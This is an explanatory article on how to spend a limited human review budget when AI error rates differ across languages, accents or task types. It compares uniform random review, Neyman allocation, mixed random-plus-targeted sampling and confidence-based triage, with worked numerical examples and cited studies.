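# How to spend a limited human review budget when AI error rates differ between groups of inputs

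## The problem: few reviewers and uneven AI errors

Organisations that use AI to transcribe, translate, classify or write at volume often employ people to check the results, but those people can rarely check all of them. Allocating human review means choosing which outputs they check. Users receive the rest with any errors uncorrected. The choice matters because a system that does well on one language, accent or document type can do badly on another, so an hour of review removes far more errors on some kinds of input than on others.

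The review budget is the reviewer time, or the number of reviews, available for a batch of AI outputs. A subgroup is a set of inputs that share a feature such as language, dialect, patient type or document type. Residual error is the error that remains after review, measured as a count or as a rate within a subgroup.

Human review capacity does not automatically grow with AI output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this problem in software, where a fleet of AI agents can produce more patches without adding any time for review. An economic model in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives the checked share of output as m + (1 − m)·f, where m is the share of checking that machines can do and f is the fraction of the rest that people have capacity to check. If m = 0.2 and people can check half of the rest, 60% of output is checked. If output doubles with the same staff, the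 share drops to 40%. The equation covers only capacity and does not show which outputs reviewers should check.

The shortage of reviewers is visible in AI research itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also reports more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. Automatic filters can reduce the number of outputs awaiting review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) presents a filter for AI-generated solutions to hard problems. When it was allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid solutions, it cut the number of invalid ones awaiting an expert by 52% on one benchmark and 34% on another, leaving the rest for experts to review.

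Research on scalable oversight began with the same shortage of human review. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues defined scalable oversight in 2016 as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI models.

A review can correct an output before anyone relies on it. Reviewing a random sample also measures the system's error rate, even if nobody fixes the errors, and the reviewer's answer can serve as a training label, an example from which the model learns later. One review may serve all three purposes, but the best outputs to review depend on the purpose. Reviewing an output that was already right corrects nothing, but it counts as much towards measuring the error rate as reviewing a wrong one.

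### How uneven the errors are

Uneven errors are well documented in speech recognition. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings of accented English. It measured word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or adds, as a share of the words spoken. In each set, it compared a standard accent, American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest error rate. Averaged over the systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish against southern British English) to 26 (Vietnamese-accented against American English).

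Newer systems did not reliably close the gap. It shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those the latest system returned it to its average for the whole period. For speakers of Nkore-influenced English, word error rate on one set of sentences rose by 65 points from one system to the next one released. Those two systems came from different companies, so the rise does not mean that one developer's system got worse, but an organisation that switches models cannot assume that its old error rates still apply.

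Picking the worst of up to 22 accents after seeing the results produces larger gaps than fixing the comparison in advance. Gaps between broader groups are smaller. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial systems on speakers from the Pacific Northwest and found a mean word error rate of 15% for Caucasian Americans and 20% to 23% for African American, Yakama and ChicanX speakers.

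Error rates vary more across languages and dialects. For the eleven dictation systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), word error rate was below 5% on several European sets and between 49% and 62% on Emirati Arabic. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a correct transcript can differ from the reference text. Still, 21 of the 220 non-English clips had error rates above 30% on every system, so switching between these suppliers would not fix them. Of those 21 clips, 20 were Emirati or Saudi Arabic.

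The other main case is medical. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, took 34 sets of instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families, split them into 148 sections, and had both professionals and an AI system translate them. Other professional translators scored the results without knowing which was which. In Spanish, 7% of the AI-translated sections contained an error likely to affect care, the same as for the professionals. The AI rate was 41% in Vietnamese, against 14% for the professionals, 52% against 20% in Chinese, and 92% against 13% in Somali. In one AI translation, an instruction to check the position of a nasogastric tube before each feeding referred to a "test tube" instead. The hospital had chosen a dedicated translation system over a large language model, partly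 for fear of invented content, so the figures describe only that system.

These figures also depend on what counts as one output, so anyone comparing subgroups needs to choose the unit first. By section, errors that could affect care were nearly 14 times as common in Somali as in Spanish. By whole instruction set, 97% of Somali sets and 24% of Spanish sets had at least one such error, a ratio of about four.

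A subgroup can also be a type of task rather than a group of people. *The Checking Problem* (2026) tested models on office workflows for regulated firms. One model scored 0.927 overall but 0.319 on reconciliation, which involves finding whether a statement fails to balance and by how much. A buyer who saw only the overall score would have had no reason to send the reconciliations to a human reviewer.

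Having people check everything can take too long. US health care rules come close to requiring this. Martos and colleagues explain that the rules prohibit machine translation of medical documents without human review when accuracy is essential. But professional translation commonly takes several days, and a family leaving hospital needs the instructions immediately.

Checks can also be inadequate in practice even when every output must be checked. British police run about 25,000 face searches a month against custody photographs. Trained users must look at every potential match, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The test found that in some circumstances the algorithm wrongly returned people from certain groups more often. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white,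 4% for Asian and 5.5% for Black subjects. In November 2026 police inspectors found that some investigators had acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, according to a Guardian story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### What a correction costs

The time a review takes also varies, and it can be longest for the inputs where the AI makes the most errors. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) timed people correcting automatic transcripts of Bambara, a Malian language that many people speak but few write. Ten transcribers working from home needed 36 hours of work for each hour of audio. Three of them, working under observation with reliable power and internet, needed about 30 hours. The transcribers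 reported trouble with dialect differences and fitting sounds to a script they do not use in daily life.

*Halving transcription time* (Sponholz, Weilinghoff and Schopf, 2025) reports that a doctoral student corrected automatic transcripts of 12 interviews in standard German in about 2.3 hours per hour of audio, at a word error rate of 17.4%. That is a thirteenth of the laboratory figure for Bambara. The comparison is rough because the Malian team was producing training data from clips a couple of seconds long, while the student wanted readable text for content analysis. It also doesn't control for the quality of the automatic drafts. Even if language accounts for only half of the ratio, the difference is large enough to include in a budget.

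Review time depends partly on the error rate. Correcting a transcript is faster than typing it from scratch only when the error rate is below about 30%, according to earlier work cited in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). All eleven dictation systems were well above that on Emirati Arabic, so reviewing their transcripts may amount to retyping them. The time saved by editing also varies in translation. *Direction matters* cites an analysis of 90 million words in 11 language pairs, in which editing machine output ranged from 130% faster than translating from scratch to 7% slower.

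### The gain from one review

Four quantities matter when correcting the AI's outputs in a subgroup g. The error rate e is the share of the subgroup's outputs that are wrong. The fix rate c is the share of reviewed wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The harm rate d is the share of reviewed correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Each review uses k units of the budget.

Now draw one output at random from the subgroup and review it. With probability e it is wrong, and the reviewer repairs it with probability c, so the review removes e·c errors on average. With probability 1 − e it was right all along, and the reviewer spoils it with probability d, which adds (1 − e)·d errors. The expected gain per unit of cost is therefore

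[e·c − (1 − e)·d] / k

The formula treats every error as equally bad, but a hospital would want to give dangerous errors more weight. It also assumes that cases are picked at random within the subgroup, though the model's own confidence score may allow a better choice. With random picks, the expected gain from each review stays the same until the subgroup runs out.

### A running example

Take a batch of 10,000 outputs from two subgroups:

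| Subgroup | Outputs | Share wrong | Errors without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 4% | 360 |
| B | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |
| Both | 10,000 | 6.1% | 610 |

The budget is 1,000 units. Unless stated otherwise, each review uses 1 unit, which is enough to check a tenth of the batch, and the fix rate is 0.9 and the harm rate is 0. These assumptions are optimistic. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* cites studies in which people correcting automatic transcripts reduced errors by only 30% to 50%.

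Group B accounts for a tenth of the outputs and 41% of the errors. Most errors are in A, but only 4% of A's outputs contain one, compared with 25% of B's. If a review has a 90% chance of removing an error, reviewing a random output from A removes 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 errors on average, and reviewing one from B removes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, about six times as many.

The harm rate matters most where the model is accurate, because most of the outputs reviewers see there are correct. If reviewers wrongly changed 4% of correct outputs, a random review in A would add slightly more errors than it removed (0.036 − 0.0384 = −0.0024 errors removed on average), while a random review in B would still remove a net 0.195 errors on average.

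If the goal were to measure errors, most of the reviews would go to A instead. Neyman allocation, a sampling rule from 1934, gives more measurements to groups that are larger, more variable or cheaper to measure. To estimate the error rate of the whole batch as precisely as possible, the rule puts about 800 of the 1,000 reviews in A and 200 in B, because A is nine times the size. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) adapts this rule to a budget of human answers that anchor AI predictions, for cases where nobody knows in advance how reliable the AI is on each question. The method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 4.5% fewer human answers on a real survey of 68 questions, and up to 22.7% fewer in a simulation. An equal split can therefore be a reasonable choice for measuring errors, but whether it is reasonable for correcting them depends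 on what the corrections are for.

### Three aims

Debate about how to allocate scarce resources has a longer history in medicine. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) group the rules for allocating organs, vaccines and intensive-care beds into four families. Maximising total benefit, favouring the worst-off and treating people equally also apply to review, while the fourth, rewarding social usefulness, has no obvious counterpart. They conclude that no single principle captures everything that matters. The stakes are usually far lower in a review queue than in a transplant list, but the disagreement about how to allocate is similar.

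An operator who wants the fewest errors overall tries to reduce the total of 610, regardless of who benefits. This approach is easy to defend when all errors are about equally harmful. Its weakness is that 300 remaining errors count the same whether they are spread across everyone or fall on one small group.

The second aim is to minimize worst-group error, which is the highest error rate remaining in any subgroup after review. In the example, the worst subgroup is B, at 25% before review. Persad and colleagues support priority for the worst-off in general but reject simply treating the sickest first, partly because that ignores how much the patient stands to gain. Spending a review budget on the worst subgroup can go wrong in the same way if reviewers can correct few of its errors, or if review there is as expensive as it is for Bambara.

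Equal treatment is harder to define. For goods that cannot be divided, Persad and colleagues take it to mean equal chances, as in a lottery, which is quick, hard to corrupt and requires little knowledge about the recipients. Reviewing the same percentage of every subgroup, chosen at random, is such a lottery. But a user in group B might want an output as reliable as the ones group A gets, rather than an equal chance of review. This is a different kind of equality, and it may require very unequal amounts of review.

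## Reviewing the same share of every group

The simplest rule is uniform review, which selects outputs at random, each with the same chance. In the example that chance is one in ten, so about 900 reviews go to group A and 100 to group B. The selection needs only a random number generator. It works without a confidence score and when the organisation does not know which group an output belongs to, as is common with dialect or ethnicity. Bad estimates of the group error rates cannot affect the selection, because it does not use them.

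An equal chance of review also protects people from a selection rule that singles them out. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used risk profiles to choose which students to check for wrongly claiming the higher grant for living away from home. In a letter to parliament, the education minister said that some groups, including students with a migration background, had a disproportionately high chance of being checked (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026). An earlier minister had replaced the profiles with a random sample in which every student is equally likely to be checked, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. The state is now reversing the financial measures it took under the old method between 2012 and June 2023, which meant analysing about 10,000 files, according to the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur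 en Wetenschap's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026).

The Dutch case supports equal chances most strongly when a check is a burden, such as a home visit. For someone relying on an AI translation, a review is usually a benefit, so an equal chance of getting one is less fair when one group needs it six times as much. The Dutch ministry is itself working towards an alternative to random selection, a new risk-based model that would be effective without discriminating, but it lacks enough clean, reliable data on past checks to validate one.

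### Errors that targeted review never observes

The strongest reason for random review is the information it provides. If reviewers check only the outputs that some rule flags, nobody sees the errors among the rest. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the true answer is available only for a non-random subset of cases. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it in machine learning in 2017, and notes that medicine has long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. A diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is when doctors give a definitive test only to patients they select.

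Suppose a rule flags 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs in the example, and reviewers find 200 errors among them. The other 9,000 outputs then contain 410 errors, but the review log would look the same if they contained 10. Reviewers could not tell these cases apart by checking the flagged outputs more carefully, but they probably could by checking 100 random unflagged outputs, because they would find four or five errors on average in the first case and usually none in the second.

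The model's own confidence cannot reliably identify the errors that uniform review misses, because the model can be confident and wrong. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that methods relying on an algorithm's assessment of itself do not carry over directly to settings where some cases have no labels, since nobody can assess the accuracy of either humans or machines on those cases. Reviewing 10% of every group reaches about a tenth of all errors, including about a tenth of the errors the model is most confident about.

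The most important errors can be in the records that a model did not flag. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an audit of 350 LinkedIn records that the language model Qwen had checked for a characteristic. Qwen had missed it in 62 records and wrongly reported it in 8. After weighting the sample to represent all the records, misses accounted for about 91% of the bias in the statistical estimate, with a 90% interval from 58% to 99%. An audit of only the records Qwen had flagged would have found only the false reports. The researchers therefore audited unflagged records in the second wave. When they added a rule based on location, the misses' share fell to about half, and the second wave covered both flagged and unflagged records.

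A fairness check can have the same limitation. The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag requests for advance benefit payments that may be fraudulent, and staff then decide each flagged case. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged each group and how often staff confirmed those flags. It found that the model flagged people without UK nationality more often, but that staff were no more likely to reject their flagged requests than those of UK nationals. The model also flagged some age groups more often, but staff confirmed a smaller share of those flags, and DWP decided to retrain the model. These two measures can reveal excessive checks on a group, but not how much fraud the model missed in each group, because the confirmation rate covers only flagged requests.

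### Why the gap between groups remains

Uniform review is much weaker as a way to correct errors. If reviewers check a share s of a group and their fix rate is c, the group's error rate falls from e to

e · (1 − s·c)

With s = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the factor is 0.91 in both groups. The error rate falls from 4% to 3.64% in A and from 25% to 22.75% in B. That leaves 555 of the original 610 errors, and B's rate is still 6.25 times A's.

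If reviewers spend all 1,000 reviews on B instead, its error rate drops to 2.5% while A's stays at 4%, leaving 385 errors. This removes 225 errors, compared with 55 under uniform review. Under uniform review, reviewers spend most of their time checking correct outputs from A, since on average 864 of the 900 they check there contain no error.

Uniform review would bring B's error rate down to 4% only if the operator checked 93% of the batch, or about 9,330 outputs. Reviewing only outputs from B would achieve the same rate with about 930.

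The ratio stays exactly constant only when reviewers correct the same share of errors in both groups and never damage a correct output. If they fixed 90% of the errors they saw in A but only 50% in B, uniform review would leave error rates of 3.64% in A and 23.75% in B, and the ratio would grow to 6.5. If they instead fixed 90% in both groups but wrongly changed 4% of the correct outputs they saw, A's error rate would rise slightly to 4.02% and B's would fall to 23.05%. The ratio would then shrink to 5.7, partly because review had made A worse.

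### Choosing a sample to measure errors

The main remaining argument for uniform review is measurement. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, meaning that the estimates would average out to the true rate over many samples. But this does not require reviewing the same share of every group. The operator has to select outputs at random, give every output some chance of selection, and know what that chance was.

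The operator can then weight each reviewed output by one divided by its chance of selection, a method called Horvitz–Thompson estimation. Suppose reviewers check 170 outputs from A and 830 from B, and on average find 6.8 errors in A and 207.5 in B. Each reviewed output in A represents about 53 outputs and each one in B about 1.2, so the weighted total is 360 + 250 = 610, the correct number of errors.

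For the error rate of the whole batch, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate. It makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to

W · √(V/k)

where W is the group's share of all outputs, V is the variance within the group and k is the cost of a review. For outputs that are either right or wrong, V = e(1 − e), which is 0.0384 in A and 0.1875 in B. With equal costs, the products are 0.176 for A and 0.043 for B, so B's exact share is 197 of the 1,000 reviews. If a review in B cost four units instead of one, the same budget would buy 82 reviews in B and 671 in A.

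An operator who wants equally precise estimates for the two groups should instead make n proportional to V, because the variance of a group's estimate is V/n. This puts 830 reviews in B.

The table compares these choices. The standard error, in percentage points, is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate. The calculation assumes that the batch is a sample from a continuing stream of similar outputs and that selection within each group is random.

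| Allocation | Reviews in A / B | Standard error, overall | Standard error, A / B | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of each group | 900 / 100 | 0.73 | 0.65 / 4.3 | 555 |
| Best for the overall rate | 803 / 197 | 0.69 | 0.69 / 3.1 | 537 |
| Equal precision for both groups | 170 / 830 | 1.36 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 417 |
| Everything on B | 0 / 1,000 | no estimate | none / 1.4 | 385 |

Uniform review estimates the overall error rate almost as precisely as the best possible allocation, needing about 1,105 reviews to match Neyman allocation with 1,000. It measures the smaller group, B, poorly. With 100 reviews in B, a 95% confidence interval extends about 8.5 points either side of B's 25% error rate, which makes it hard to tell whether B is improving from month to month. The equal-precision allocation measures both groups reasonably well and removes most of the errors that reviewing only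 B would remove.

To use Neyman allocation, the operator needs to know V, which depends on the error rates they are trying to measure. One solution is to guess V from the model's confidence. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on collections of AI outputs that people had already judged in full, so they could compare each estimate with the right answer. They divided the outputs into ten bands by automatic score, then compared sampling each band in proportion to its size with sampling based on guessed variance. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect of using the guesses ranged from a 49.5% reduction in squared error to a 71.7% increase, and the error increased for six systems.

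The worst result came in the top band, where the automatic scores were close to 1, implying that almost every answer was good. But people accepted only 77% of those answers, so the guessed variance was much too low and cut that band's sample from 25 answers to 5. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bands, which amounts to uniform review with the bands as the groups. Sampling without the bands raised the squared error by 7% to 62% on the datasets of human preferences.

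Better sampling also cannot correct for reviewers who are wrong or who disagree. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three people read 651 descriptions of grants to US universities and decide which were for research. The estimated total of research grants shifted by $3.93 billion depending on the reader, 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. If reviewers miss a larger share of errors in one language than in another, even a random sample will understate the first language's error rate.

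### Learning error rates while spending the budget

An operator can also begin with little knowledge of the groups and adjust the sample as reviews come in, as Ye and colleagues do with survey questions. Their method rests on prediction-powered inference, a way of combining a few human answers with many cheap AI predictions. The estimate for one question is

h + λ · (M − m)

Here h is the average human answer in the sample, m is the average AI prediction for the same sample, and M is the average AI prediction for everyone. The weight λ determines how much the predictions count, and at λ = 0 they have no effect on the estimate.

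The same formula can estimate an error rate. Suppose the model's predicted chance of error averages 10% over all of group B. Reviewers check 100 of the group's outputs, for which the prediction averages 12%, and find 27 wrong. The sample was apparently a little harder than the group as a whole, so with λ = 1 the estimate is 27 + (10 − 12) = 25%. The human answers correct for the model's large underestimate of its error rate. The predictions help to the extent that they are higher for the outputs that are wrong.

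How many human answers a question needs depends on its residual variance, the variation in human answers that remains after the best use of the AI predictions. Ye and colleagues write it as A. When AI predictions are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is A/n, where n is the number of human answers. Neyman allocation then applies with A in place of V: n should be proportional to √(w·A/c), where w is the importance of the question and c is the cost of an answer. Since nobody knows A at the outset, the method learns it as follows:

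1. Collect a few human answers to every question. The experiments used three.
2. For each question, fit λ and calculate the residual variance from the answers so far.
3. Add a margin for uncertainty, which is larger when the question has few answers. The result is an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high estimate of A.
4. Multiply the bound by w and divide it by c·n². This approximates how much one more answer would reduce the error per unit of cost.
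5. Collect an answer to the question with the highest value, update its figures, and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

Step 4 uses n² because one more answer lowers A/n by about A/n². For two questions with ten answers each and residual variances of 4 and 1, the reductions are about 0.04 and 0.01. The margin in step 3 is there because three answers to a hard question can happen to be similar, which makes the question look easy. Without the margin, it might not get enough further answers to correct the mistake. Ye and colleagues prove that, for a version of the method with a theoretically derived margin, the extra error from not knowing the variances in advance shrinks roughly as ln B/B², where B is the budget. The error itself shrinks only as 1/B, so the extra error approaches zero as a share of it as the budget grows.

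In simulations with 100 questions and 2,000 human answers, the method's expected error was 3.4% above that of an ideal allocation made with every variance known. When each question got the same number of answers, the expected error was 36.4% above the ideal.

On the real survey of 68 questions, where the AI predicted each respondent's answers, the saving was at most the 4.5% mentioned earlier. With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, the equal split was more accurate.

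The gain was smaller mainly because the equal split's error was already only about 10% above the ideal on the survey. Residual variances differed by a factor of ten between the easiest and hardest questions, but the ideal number of answers depends on the square root of the variance, so it differed by a factor of only about three. In Ye and colleagues' simulations, too, the equal split came closer to the ideal when the questions were more alike. Its measured error was then only 6.4% above the ideal, compared with 36.7% when the questions differed most.

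The AI predictions also gave the method little information. For 21 of the 68 questions, the AI predicted the same answer for every respondent. People's answers were noisy too, which no allocation can change. They agreed only moderately better with the same people's earlier answers than with the AI's predictions (0.817 against 0.757, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The method also used the same answers to guide the sampling and to calculate the estimate, which caused another problem. When the early answers to a yes-or-no question happened to be mostly the same, the method treated the question as easy and collected few more answers, even though the estimate was still wrong. Error rates are averages of yes-or-no answers, so a review programme with small samples would have the same problem.

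An equal split in this research means the same number of answers for every question, not the same share of every group. In the running example, that would be 500 reviews in each group. If both groups' error rates matter equally, the ideal is 312 reviews in A and 688 in B. The sum of the two variances is about 14% above the ideal with an equal split, but nearly five times the ideal with equal shares, which put 900 reviews in A and 100 in B. Equal numbers are therefore a good starting point for an operator who wants to know how each group is doing, and a learning method may add little. Equal shares are a poor starting point whenever the groups differ greatly in size.

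### Keeping a random sample alongside targeted review

Spending only part of the budget on random reviews can provide most of the measurement benefit. The US tax agency, the IRS, has long divided its audits this way. It randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and chooses others because they look likely to understate what is owed. The random audits also provide training data for the model that helps select the targeted ones.

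*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the results of random tax audits from 2006 to 2014 to test ways of both recovering underpaid tax and estimating the average underpayment, with 600 audits a year. Purely random selection recovered $12.7 million, while always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million. But when a model was trained on those returns, its estimate of the average underpayment was biased by 16.4%. Choosing a tenth of the returns at random reduced that bias by a factor of more than 2.5.

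Another method tested gave riskier returns a higher but known chance of selection. It recovered $41.5 million and its estimates had almost no bias, so targeting and unbiased measurement are compatible. However, the estimates were less precise, varying about twice as much between runs as those from purely random audits.

That variation comes from outputs with a very low chance of selection. If reviewers find an error in an output that had a one in a thousand chance, it counts as a thousand errors. Setting a minimum chance for every output limits this effect. In Koomullil's tests, sampling guided by predicted error did worse than sampling by dollar value alone when the predictions were poorly calibrated. When some chances of selection were close to zero, the confidence intervals missed the true value too often. A minimum chance improved the intervals and reduced, but did not eliminate, the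 loss from bad predictions.

DWP uses a mixed design in a live service. According to the December 2025 description in its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff receive both high-risk requests and requests from a stratified random control group. They see no risk score and do not know whether the model generated a referral, so they cannot simply assume that a case is suspicious. DWP uses the random group as a baseline and reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. Texas also includes random checks in its automated exam scoring.

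In the running example, suppose the operator reserves 200 of the 1,000 reviews for a random sample of the whole batch and assigns the other 800 to B. About 180 of the randomly sampled items come from A and 20 from B. The batch ends with 419 errors, 34 more than if every review had gone to B but 136 fewer than under uniform review. In return, the operator can estimate A's error rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points and would notice if it rose sharply.

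The reserve's size should depend on what it needs to detect. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose audits of AI-generated research, want some of the audits to be random or stratified across an organisation's units to reveal trends, and warn that this requires a sufficient budget. A 95% chance of finding at least one error takes 59 random reviews if 5% of a group's outputs are wrong, and 299 if only 1% are. A small group will rarely get that many reviews from a single batch, but an operator can pool random reviews from several batches as long as the model and the mix of inputs have not changed.

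## Reviewing the outputs the model is least sure of

Uniform review does not account for some outputs being more likely to be wrong than others. Many AI systems can give each output a confidence score, which should be higher when the output is more likely to be right. In confidence-based triage, reviewers start with the lowest-scoring outputs in the batch and work upward until the budget runs out.

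Triage is closely related to selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and people handle the rest. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow on character recognition.

Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the model's more confident answers tend to be more accurate. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. In a small test in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a language model got 62 of 100 items right, so its risk at full coverage was 38%. The risk was 29% among its 75 most confident answers and 6% among its 50 most confident. A reviewer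 who checked the other 50 would have seen 35 of the 38 errors.

### When ranking by error probability is optimal

Under Chow's rule, a model hands over an input when answering has a higher expected loss than handing over. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and handing over has a loss of 0.2. The expected loss from answering equals the probability of an error, so the model should hand over any input where that probability exceeds 20%. The total loss is a sum over inputs, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input minimises the expected total. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states the rule for other kinds of loss, using the same reasoning.

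The rule does not need exact probabilities. It only needs each estimate to be on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that answers with an 88% and a 96% chance of being right get the same treatment when the threshold is 80%. But Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

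Chow's rule puts a price on each review and lets the number of reviews vary, whereas a review budget fixes the number. Let pᵢ be the probability that output i is wrong, and let S be the set of outputs that people review. Assume that every review costs the same, that reviewers correct a share c of the wrong outputs they see, and that they leave correct outputs alone. The expected number of errors left is

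(sum of pᵢ over all outputs) − c · (sum of pᵢ over S)

Only the second sum depends on the choice of S. Suppose S includes output i but leaves out output j, which is more likely to be wrong. Replacing i with j would remove c · (pⱼ − pᵢ) more errors on average, so S was not the best choice. The best S therefore contains the outputs with the highest error probabilities.

The ranking also stays the same if reviewers sometimes make correct outputs wrong, provided this harm rate, d, is the same for every output. The expected gain from a review, p·c − (1 − p)·d, still rises with p, but it is negative when p is below d/(c + d). With a fix rate c of 0.9 and a harm rate of 0.04, that threshold is 4.3%, just above group A's error rate of 4%.

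The other conditions matter more:

- If the probabilities are in the wrong order, reviewers check correct outputs while riskier ones go out. Probabilities that are all too high or too low do no damage as long as the order is right.
- If review times differ, the ranking can waste time. One output with a 30% chance of error may take ten minutes to review, while two outputs with a 20% chance take five minutes each. The ranking picks the single output and removes 0.27 errors on average, where the pair would have removed 0.36.
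- If fix rates differ, the ranking can fill the queue with errors that reviewers cannot repair. An output with a 60% chance of error and a fix rate of 0.2 offers a gain of 0.12, less than half the 0.27 from one with a 30% chance and a fix rate of 0.9.
- If some errors do more harm than others, the ranking still puts a probable spelling mistake ahead of a less probable mistake in a drug dose.

A ranking that finds errors almost perfectly can still lose much of its benefit if some types of error are harder to correct than others. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a set of 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk selected about 142 wrong answers, but the available evidence gave a definite correction for only about 43 of them. A ranking that also weighed how correctable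 and how serious each type of error was selected 144 wrong answers, of which about 102 were correctable. Fixed rules, not human reviewers, determined which answers were correctable, so the test shows that the problem can arise but not how large it is in practice.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if the confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct, so that 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are right. It ranks well if correct outputs tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a random correct output has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

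A model that gets 30% of items right and reports 30% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are the same. Sorting by this score gives reviewers a random sample. A model with the same accuracy that reports 99% confidence on every correct item and 98% on every wrong one is very badly calibrated, but it ranks the items perfectly. Reviewers who start with the lowest scores would see every error before any correct item.

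A milder version of the first case occurs in practice. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which maths problems it could solve. It predicted success on 82.4% of them and solved 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual predictions were right, so predicting success every time would have been slightly more accurate.

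Recalibrating a model after training therefore does little to improve triage. Rabanser and Papernot explain that if an adjustment preserves the order of the scores, the same outputs still have the lowest scores. They tested temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides the model's raw scores by a constant, on image classifiers. It consistently improved calibration but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because it changed the order.

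With a fixed budget, only the order matters. If people can review 1,000 outputs, they take the 1,000 lowest scores, whatever the values. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, show how this determines the error rate among the outputs nobody reviews:

e · (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here e is the error rate of the whole batch, b is the share of the batch that is reviewed, and R is the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed part. With e and b fixed, only a higher R lowers the result.

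AUROC is an imperfect guide to R. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends only on the average of R over all budgets from 0% to 100%. It therefore gives as much weight to performance at 80% review as at 5%, though few operators have the budget to review 80% of outputs. For one model on school maths problems, Gulati and Wunder could not establish any difference in AUROC between two confidence scores, but reviewing 5% of outputs caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors with one score than with the other.

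### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Ranking outputs by the model's confidence shows which to review first but not where to stop. An operator who promises that at most 2% of unreviewed outputs will be wrong also needs to know the error rate among the outputs left unreviewed at each confidence threshold. Raw confidence scores rarely provide a reliable estimate of that rate.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, solve this with a held-out set, meaning labelled examples set aside for the purpose. Their method works with any confidence score:

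1. Choose an error limit, an acceptable chance of breaking it, and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the held-out outputs that the model would release without review, and count the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate, a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed.
4. Use the threshold that releases the most outputs while keeping its bound within the limit. If none qualifies, the limit is out of reach with this model and score.

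Suppose 1,000 held-out outputs pass the threshold for release and 20 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.9% by the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for proportions. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula, gives 5.9%, so how much people have to review can depend on which formula is used.

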